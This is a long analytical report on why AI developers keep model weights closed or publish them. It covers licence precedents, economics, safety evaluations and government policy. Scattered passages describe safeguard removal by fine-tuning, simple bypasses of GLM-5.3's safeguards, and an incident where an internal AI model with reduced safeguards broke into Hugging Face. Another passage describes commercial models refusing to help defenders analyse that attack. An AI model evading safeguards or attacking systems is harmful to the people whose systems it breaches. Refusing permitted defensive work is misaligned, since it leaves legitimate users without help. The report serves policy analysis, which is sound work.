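Makers of database software faced the problem of resale years before AI developers did. MongoDB published its database under the AGPL, an open-source licence. A company that modified the software and sold it as an online service had to publish its changes or buy a commercial licence. In October 2018 MongoDB switched to a stricter licence of its own, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which required anyone selling MongoDB as a service to also publish the software they used to run that service. Few cloud companies would want to do that, so in practice most needed a deal with MongoDB.

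MongoDB (2018) complained that once an open-source project became interesting, cloud companies could easily take all the value and give little back. It had spent about $300 million on research and development over the previous decade and wanted to protect that investment. Amazon's cloud business responded with a database that imitated MongoDB's responses, so customers could keep using their MongoDB tools, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS pushes Mongo DB compatible alternative as licences change*.

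In January 2021, Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, moved from Apache 2.0 to a choice between the SSPL and its own licence. WP Tavern's *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing* quotes the company as wanting to stop others from selling its products as a service "without collaborating with us". Elastic mainly blamed Amazon. That April, Amazon created OpenSearch, a separate version (or fork) of Elasticsearch that it would develop itself, as Willison recounts in *Elasticsearch is open source again*.

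Redis, which makes a fast database that many websites use, did the same in March 2024. It said it paid for most of the development while most of the commercial sales went through the largest cloud companies (ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete”*). AWS, Google and Oracle then supported another fork, Valkey.

| Company | Tightened its licence | Response of the cloud companies | Returned to open source |
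|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | Amazon built a compatible database | No |
| Elastic | January 2021 | Amazon started OpenSearch | August 2024 |
| Redis | March 2024 | AWS, Google and Oracle backed Valkey | May 2025 |

Elastic and Redis both relented by adding the AGPL as an option. Neither returned to its original permissive licence, so a cloud company that modifies their software and sells it under the AGPL still has to publish its changes. MongoDB gave up trying to get the SSPL approved as an open-source licence but still defends it in its *Server Side Public License FAQ*.

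Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote that the company's licence change was painful but had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) gives a more mixed account. Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, says the company achieved its goal, since AWS and Google now maintain their own version, but damaged its relationship with the people who use and improve Redis. That version, Valkey, had more than 700 contributors by the time Redis returned to an open-source licence, according to The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source*. It's hard to call that a success for Redis, because a licence that drives cloud companies to a rival product doesn't make them pay. Companies are also unlikely to admit mistakes when explaining their own decisions.

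*Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, attributes such licence changes largely to pressure from investors. It notes that only publicly traded companies disclose enough to check whether the changes paid off, so the sample is very small.

These companies are a good precedent for the licences of Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, which also single out businesses that sell hosted access. They are a weaker precedent for closing weights, because all three kept their source code public. They also tightened their terms after their software became popular, as Moonshot did, and not because it was technically ahead of its competitors.

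Forks are a much smaller threat to an AI developer than to a software company. Amazon could take the last open version of Elasticsearch and keep improving it with a team of programmers. Anyone can keep using and fine-tuning the last open version of a model, but matching the next generation usually takes an expensive new training run. A developer that closes its next flagship therefore has little to fear from copies of the previous one. Its customers are more likely to leave for another developer's open-weight model, as they could when Alibaba closed its flagships in the spring of 2026.

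### Paying for the next model

Training costs don't appear in the inequality because a developer has already spent the money when it decides whether to publish. They matter when it has to pay for the next model. If that model costs $300 million, the leader in the example can pay for it from one year of closed sales, but not from the $60 million that publishing is worth, some of which is reputation and recruiting rather than cash. The laggard can't afford the next model either way. It needs investors or a rich parent company, so it may as well publish if that helps attract them. If investors hesitate, it may have to charge businesses to survive, as Stability AI did.

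Models have become so expensive to develop that developers can afford to give away less. One leading model can now cost about as much as MongoDB spent on research and development in a decade. MongoDB could earn that money back over many years, because customers rarely replace a database. AI developers have much less time, because the price of using a model as capable as the best of 2023 has since fallen about a thousandfold, according to Demirer and colleagues.

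This pushes developers to charge as much as they can while their model is among the best, but it also means closed weights soon lose their value. The leader in the example gives up $450 million a year by publishing, or about $8.7 million a week. If a rival would match its model in six weeks, the leader would lose about $52 million by publishing right away. Publishing is worth $60 million, so it would be the better choice. If the lead would last four months, the leader would lose $150 million by publishing right away and should wait.

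A developer can close its model temporarily, selling hosted access while the model commands a premium and publishing the weights afterwards, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 after 11 days and Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2 after ten weeks. The drawback is that an older model attracts less attention and fewer users. Developers with competitors close behind can't wait long, which may be one reason the Chinese developers have published so quickly.

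### Copying by rivals

Published weights also help competitors build their own models. They reveal a model's size and design, and a rival can use them to generate unlimited training text on its own machines, where the developer can't see or stop it. The leader has the most to lose from this, because it would learn little from a laggard's weights. The second-period cost in Xu and colleagues' game covers only the part of this problem that makes a rival's model easier for customers to adopt. The game leaves out any improvement in the rival's underlying model, which is probably what worries a leading developer most.

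Closing the weights slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Rivals can still pay for access to the hosted model and distil their own from its answers, although the developer can look for suspicious accounts and block them. Staff also take what they know to their next employer. Liang's argument that closing gives only a short advantage is therefore reasonable. But the more rivals need the weights to catch up, the more publishing them shortens the period in which the leader can charge a premium.

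## How much of the closing do safety concerns explain?

Safety concerns explain several delays of weeks or months and are a good reason to keep the strongest cybersecurity models of 2026 closed, but they explain few of the earlier closures. Commercial and safety motives are hard to tell apart at the frontier because the model that earns its developer the most money is often the one that would give attackers the most new abilities.

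### The safety argument and the reply

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the argument for closing weights. Anyone with the weights can permanently remove a model's safeguards without the developer knowing, so tests of the original model don't show how a modified copy will behave.

Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders, because outsiders find flaws and programmers fix them. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI. Flaws in a model are slow and expensive to study, fixes are often difficult, and attackers can keep using the unfixed version. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks, such as helping people build biological weapons, but that some later models would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Developers might release those models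 once society had better defences.

Kapoor and colleagues replied in 2024 that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond that of closed models or older tools such as web search. They looked at studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most had not made that comparison. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, where people could learn from earlier technology. They expected the answers to change as models improved.

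The two positions are compatible, since Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about future models and Kapoor and colleagues were assessing the evidence on existing ones. The marginal-risk standard is also harder for a leading developer to meet than for one that is behind, because only the leader's weights give attackers something they could not get before.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this standard before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" category in OpenAI's risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

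OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b by building worst-case versions of it. It assumed the attacker had technical experts and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

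The worst-case model, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned for harm, beat the closed o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. On outside biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. On most of the biology tests, at least one rival open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do.

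These results support the decision to publish gpt-oss, but they make it harder to explain on safety grounds why o3 is still closed. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity. o3 might have reached High if attackers had fine-tuned it, and OpenAI did not include such a version in the comparison. But it could run that test and publish the weights if o3 passed.

Comparing each new model with existing open models can allow the total risk to keep growing, because each release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

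### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. At first it gave access only to selected defenders, to give them a head start before attackers had similar models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

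AISI's estimates suggest how long such a head start lasts. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

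On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint assessment of the model. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

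How much risk K3 added depends on which models it is compared with. It was well behind the best closed models, but the institutes had switched off those models' safeguards for the tests, which ordinary customers can't do. K3 was clearly ahead of other open models, since GLM-5.2 had reached only step 11. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was stronger again. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on this model. Fasano and colleagues compare it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months before GLM-5.3. The two accounts don't quite agree, and Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells a competing product. But other tests also found serious abilities. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed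 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that, with about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

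There is less evidence of actual harm. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Later that month, companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate the trouble ahead. The disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders also find more flaws when they search harder.

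Meanwhile, closed models have become more capable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had deliberately planted a route into the network that K3 completed once in ten attempts, but not into this one. Publishing Astra's weights would therefore add far more risk than publishing K3's did.

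### When does withholding protect people?

If open models catch up within months, withholding a model's weights mostly delays access to its capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models mathematically who gains from that delay. A government agency that can't download a model might steal the weights, distil the hosted version or use a foreign alternative. A volunteer who maintains open-source software probably can't do any of these. Withholding could therefore delay defenders for longer than the most capable attackers.

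In this calculation, each group finds an adequate substitute for the AI model at a constant rate, λ, per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the AI model is worth q to that group, publishing it adds q × e^(−λt) on average. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates for defenders and sophisticated attackers, and a rate of zero for opportunistic attackers, who have few resources. It assumes that the AI model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1) and shows results after one year (t = 1).

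| Group | Rate (λ) | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Publishing helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers here, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Withholding protects people if opportunists would do a lot of damage, or if defenders can find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers can. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publishing would help those attackers almost four times as much as it helps defenders. Withholding mostly delays defenders if sophisticated attackers already have something equivalent and opportunists would do little harm.

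A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. They gain a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. The chance of this is

[μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders finish their work, λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative value of 2.5 for μ, the chance is about 9 percent for two weeks, 55 percent for five months and 70 percent for a year. It never exceeds 72 percent, however long the developer waits, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

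Commey compared four policies for model weights under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, giving defenders a head start before publishing in 31 percent, staying closed in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Even removable safeguards help in the model, because they deter casual misusers. Staying closed was best in 38 percent of the cases with the most opportunistic misuse, but in less than 3 percent of those with the least. These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities. Nobody has measured how quickly real attackers and defenders find substitutes.

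An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into the company's systems, the security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the team ran a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. But an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible for the break-in, so publishing more weights would not obviously have prevented it.

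### Four tests of a safety reason

Even a company with no interest in safety might keep its weights closed. Commey points out that hosted access protects subscription income and usage data whether or not it gives defenders extra time. A safety explanation is more convincing if the company gave its reason before the decision, tied it to a measured threshold, applied it to similar models, and stuck to it after rivals published.

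Whether a company is acting consistently depends on its reason for keeping its weights closed. If it is worried about marginal risk, it should be less concerned once attackers can download an equally capable model, so keeping its own model closed after that suggests another motive. But a company that has promised never to publish models above a certain threshold should stay closed whatever its rivals do.

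| Decision | Reason given beforehand | Measured threshold | Similar models treated alike | After others published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays GPT-2 | Yes, in its 2018 charter | No | Too few models to tell | Published the full model |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-3 closed | Yes, in general terms | No | No, gpt-oss is stronger and open | Kept it closed |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark 1.1 closed | Yes, in July 2025 | Unclear | No, it later published the stronger 1.2 | Kept it closed |
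| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3 | Yes, at launch | Published scores, but no cut-off | Yes, it also delayed GLM-5.4 | No open rival was as strong in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra closed | Yes, in its risk framework | Rated "critical" in cybersecurity | No, less capable models are closed too | No open rival is as strong in cybersecurity |

The lack of a measured threshold doesn't prove bad faith. Zhang's (2026) master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help some governments develop weapons of mass destruction. A cautious company might therefore withhold a model before any test has shown it to be dangerous. Zhang also reports that nearly all the safety policies AI developers have published set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological,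 radiological and nuclear weapons, though it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

GPT-2's staged release meets these criteria best of OpenAI's early decisions, even though it had no numerical threshold. GPT-4 meets them poorly, because Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for closing it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss much more rigorously than GPT-2, but it used those tests to justify publishing a model, so they are not evidence that safety made it close one.

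Google cited competition, not safety, as the reason for its secrecy about PaLM 2. LaMDA's safety problems and commercial value may each have contributed to the earlier decision to keep its weights closed, but there is no way to tell which mattered more.

Safety concerns explain very little of the closing at Stability AI and Mistral. Stability's fees did nothing to stop misuse, and Mistral published Large 4's weights almost on schedule despite signs that the model could help attackers.

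Zuckerberg raised safety concerns in advance, but those concerns don't explain why Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed when an equally good open model was available. Muse Wonder is harder to judge because Wang's stated reasons fit either motive.

Alibaba gave no reason for closing Qwen4-Max, so there is no safety claim to test. DeepSeek has not closed any models. Before the two institutes published their results, Moonshot promised a release date for K3's weights, and it kept to that date. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro to make publishing it safer, not to avoid publishing it.

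Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the most convincing Chinese example of a release delayed for safety. In its announcement, quoted by traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said that selected security partners would test the model first. It delayed the public release by about two weeks and limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, according to KrASIA. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. By doing so, it gave up the chance to charge hosting companies a fee.

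A delay sincerely meant to improve safety can still be ineffective. Z.ai fixed the length of its delay in advance, and under Commey's illustrative rates, two weeks give defenders only a 9 percent chance of finishing in time. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 percent of their simulated tests. Z.ai hasn't set a date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights, so it could wait for the results of its safety work.

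Restricting hosted access to a model is better evidence of a safety motive than keeping its weights closed, because it turns away paying customers. Anthropic, which has never published a flagship's weights and so had none to close, restricted access to Mythos Preview, although keeping the weights would have been enough to protect its revenue. Z.ai also gave up income when it held back GLM-5.4's general API. However, a company that is short of chips might limit access too.

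Safety and revenue both favour closed weights, so we can't yet tell which motive better explains OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available, but OpenAI sells models with those skills. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one should match Astra in cybersecurity between January and April 2027. Publishing Astra's weights would then add much less risk, and if OpenAI still kept them closed, revenue would be the likelier reason.

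## Can governments close weights that developers would publish?

A government can stop a developer in its own country from publishing weights, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. China has the most influence because its developers publish the strongest open-weight models. In October 2026 it proposed export licences for the largest models, which it would grant automatically to developers who publish openly. The European Union puts extra duties on powerful models without forbidding their release. The United States encourages American developers to publish and has recently worried about Americans using Chinese models.

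### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, explains that companies may not export banned technologies at all and need a licence to export restricted ones.

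The thresholds for large models became widely known through Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists them. The catalogue would restrict a model that meets any of these conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters.
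- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

Under the draft, a model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would need an export licence whatever its size, and companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find security flaws.

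For developers who publish weights, the exceptions in China's export rules matter more than the thresholds. A commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and could export almost as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would need no licence. The spokesperson also said that the rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that offers hosted access keeps the weights, so it exports nothing under this definition.

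| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| As openly published weights | Automatic licence |
| As weights on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

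The last two rows are an odd combination. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to let one foreign bank run the closed Qwen4-Max on the bank's own servers. If it published the same weights for the whole world, the licence would be automatic. This makes sense if the ministries want Chinese open models to spread, but not if they mainly want to keep dangerous capabilities in China.

### Would Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max need licences?

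Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights came out in July and August, both exceed the thresholds. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July.

| Condition | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, 2.4 trillion |
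| Among the ten most capable | Yes, third in July | Yes, fifth in August |
| Already public on 16 October | Yes | Yes |
| Licence needed for the published weights | No | No |

Qwen3.8-Max probably doesn't reach the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It uses 95 billion parameters per token, according to DoNews' *阿里云开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B大模型权重* (2026). At six operations per parameter per token, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. For comparison, Sea-Lion v4, a Singaporean model built on an earlier Qwen, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The estimate leaves out later training by trial and error, but that would have to use a very large amount of computing to make up the difference.

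The parameter limit therefore affects Chinese developers sooner than the computing limit does. It also does not cover some strong models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or met one of the conditions on data or use. Rankings can differ on whether a model is in the top ten, as they did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

K3.1 Pro is a better test of the policy than K3 because Moonshot launched it a week after the announcement, and it was not yet public on 16 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the "3T-class" (roughly 3 trillion parameters), well over the limit. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) confirms that the automatic licences would cover future open releases of models this large.

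### Registration is already compulsory

The licences are only a proposal, but a temporary registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it exports any listed technology, even if it had already begun the export. The duty covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other kinds of transaction. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

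The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These suit a sale to one customer better than a file anyone can download for free from Hugging Face. Officials still seem to expect developers to register open releases. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan notes that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment.

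"Obtained" suggests that the ministry gave permission, but the announcement mentions only registration, not approval. The ministry may be stricter in practice than the announcement indicates. But if the account is right, both companies finished within six days, so the process was not much of an obstacle.

Registration doesn't seem to have delayed Moonshot either. TechNode reported that it had published K3.1 Pro's weights by 5 November. The wait was nearly as short as for K3, which predated the registration requirement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also remained available, even though it can find security flaws well. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described it as downloadable on 22 October.

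The ministries apparently did not adopt the catalogue in the days after comments closed. On 21 November People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised Chinese open models at length and singled out K3.1 Pro as the largest in the world, but did not mention a final catalogue. The previous revision took more than six months: the ministry published the draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the final version is dated 15 July. At the same pace, the new catalogue would arrive in late April 2027.

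Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights on 16 November, the day after comments on the draft rules closed, but the rules probably had nothing to do with it. Moonshot had just published a larger model under the same registration duty, and the draft promised automatic licences. If Alibaba had expected a stricter final version, it would have had a reason to publish quickly, since the draft exempts anything already public.

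### Does Beijing want open models or control?

Plenty of evidence suggests that the Chinese government likes open models. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". *Two Loops* (2026), by a commission that advises the US Congress on China (the USCC), describes open development and rapid deployment as central to China's approach to AI, partly because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips.

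There is also evidence that the Chinese government was considering much tighter control. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by the commerce ministry that began in June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Companies reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

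Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that both accounts are right and that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two aims. Xi next spoke in the same speech about awareness of risk and keeping AI "secure and controllable", and he has paired development with security since 2014. Webster has no doubt that the government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish, so officials evidently did not think those models posed an unacceptable risk.

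The Chinese government had reasons to tolerate some risk. Open releases spread Chinese technology, help start-ups, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster thinks this price pressure may appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls.

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will crack down on open models once they help dissidents organise. Anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to get through identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He finds it more plausible that the government would act if open models became a serious cyber threat to China itself.

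The October draft, published two months after Webster's analysis, fits his view well. It makes open publication easy while restricting or banning technology that can find security flaws or write malicious code. The ministries could later turn the same catalogue into a real barrier to publishing large models by ending automatic licences for open releases. This would not affect developers that had already posted their weights, so early registration is useful to officials who want to know about releases in advance.

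### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates developers, including foreign ones, that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Since August 2025, they have had to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. If a developer publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to provide the documentation but must still meet the copyright and training-data requirements.

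The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, whether its weights are open or closed. Qwen3.8-Max would exceed this threshold if it was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Sea-Lion v4. It is therefore probably above Europe's threshold but below China's computing limit, which is ten times as high.

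Many leading open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption anyway. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or require some users to make a separate deal. On that reading, the custom licences of Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open do not qualify. The exemption is most useful to developers who release smaller models under standard licences, such as Gemma 4. It therefore slightly reduces a company's paperwork for publishing a small model, but not for publishing its flagship.

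There is little sign that the duties have led developers to close any weights. Mistral, Moonshot and Meta all published very large models after the duties took effect. Wang's reasons for keeping Meta's best models closed did not include European law.

European law has affected licences, though. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the versions that could interpret images. Meta had complained about unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute was over data protection, not the AI Act. The weights were still public, so the restriction mostly affected businesses that wanted a valid licence.

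The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission could use this power before release to keep a model's weights off the European market. After release, the power would work much better against hosted access, which a developer can switch off, than against weights that people have already downloaded.

### American developers and Chinese weights

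The United States came closest to directly controlling weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, using the same 10²⁶ threshold that China has now proposed. Published weights were exempt. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries with limited access to American technology a reason to turn to open-source AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

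The White House went further in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a supportive environment for open models because they could become global standards. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer and proposed help such as better access to computing for start-ups and universities. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks later, but it had announced that release in March, so the plan can't have been the original reason. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, despite the official encouragement.

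American officials are less keen on open weights from China. In July 2026 the research firm Trivium China said Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their use in America. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that the chairs saw this use as a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

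| Measure | Effect on publishing weights | Effect on using them |
|---|---|---|
| China's registration duty, in force | Developers must register listed technology before exporting it | None once the weights are public |
| China's draft catalogue | Automatic licences for open releases, but a ban for models trained on core data | None once the weights are public |
| EU AI Act, in force | Duties for developers, with fewer for some open models | Separate rules for certain risky uses |
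| White House plan of 2025 | Encourages it, without requiring it | Encourages it |
| House chairs' recommendations | Support for American open models | Limits in federal work and sensitive infrastructure |

The House chairs' proposals could make posting weights less worthwhile for Moonshot, but they would not stop it from doing so. If the United States barred enough American businesses from using Kimi, Moonshot would lose users and fees from hosting companies. It would still have customers elsewhere and too few chips to serve them all, so a modest American ban probably wouldn't make it close its weights.

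## Does openness reliably recede near the frontier?

Developers don't reliably become less open as they near the frontier. Since 2020, nearly all developers of the best language models have kept those models' weights closed. But of ten developers that released models at clearly different distances from the frontier, four published less as they got closer, five did not, and one went back and forth. Several of these ten are missing from the usual lists of precedents, which mostly name companies that closed something.

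### Anthropic, xAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, did not become more closed when it took the lead, because it has never published the weights of its main models. In July 2023 its flagship, Claude 2, scored about two points below GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. On 3 December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 led every other publicly available model on a long-run index from Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

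Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the weights of some of its older models. It released Grok 1 in 2024, when its models were well behind the leading ones, and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that the Grok 2.5 licence restricts commercial derivatives. By then xAI was selling Grok 4, which scored about the same as the best models from OpenAI and Google on Epoch AI's index when it came out that July. Musk kept Grok 4's weights closed, although he had sued OpenAI for keeping GPT-4 secret.

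Musk also promised to publish Grok 3 "in about 6 months". In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would do so, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). About a year after the promise, xAI still hadn't published it, though the only source for this is a summary of a Reddit discussion, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. Safety is an unlikely reason for the delay, because DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download from May 2025, scored slightly higher than Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index.

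In July 2026 xAI published the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, a day after an outcry over the tool uploading users' files to xAI's servers (Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). The release doesn't include any model's weights.

Two American start-ups announced open models in 2026. Mira Murati, who had discussed a small open model with colleagues at OpenAI in 2022, left and founded Thinking Machines, which released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0 in July. Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October, but Lambert noted on 17 October that its weights were not out yet. Neither company was near the frontier. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one until Beam and Meta's Muse Spark Open arrived. Both start-ups fit the idea that openness suits a company that is behind, but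 their records are too short to show whether they would release the weights of a leading model.

### Thirteen developers side by side

For each developer, the table gives its main restriction, if it had one, and how close it was to the frontier at the time.

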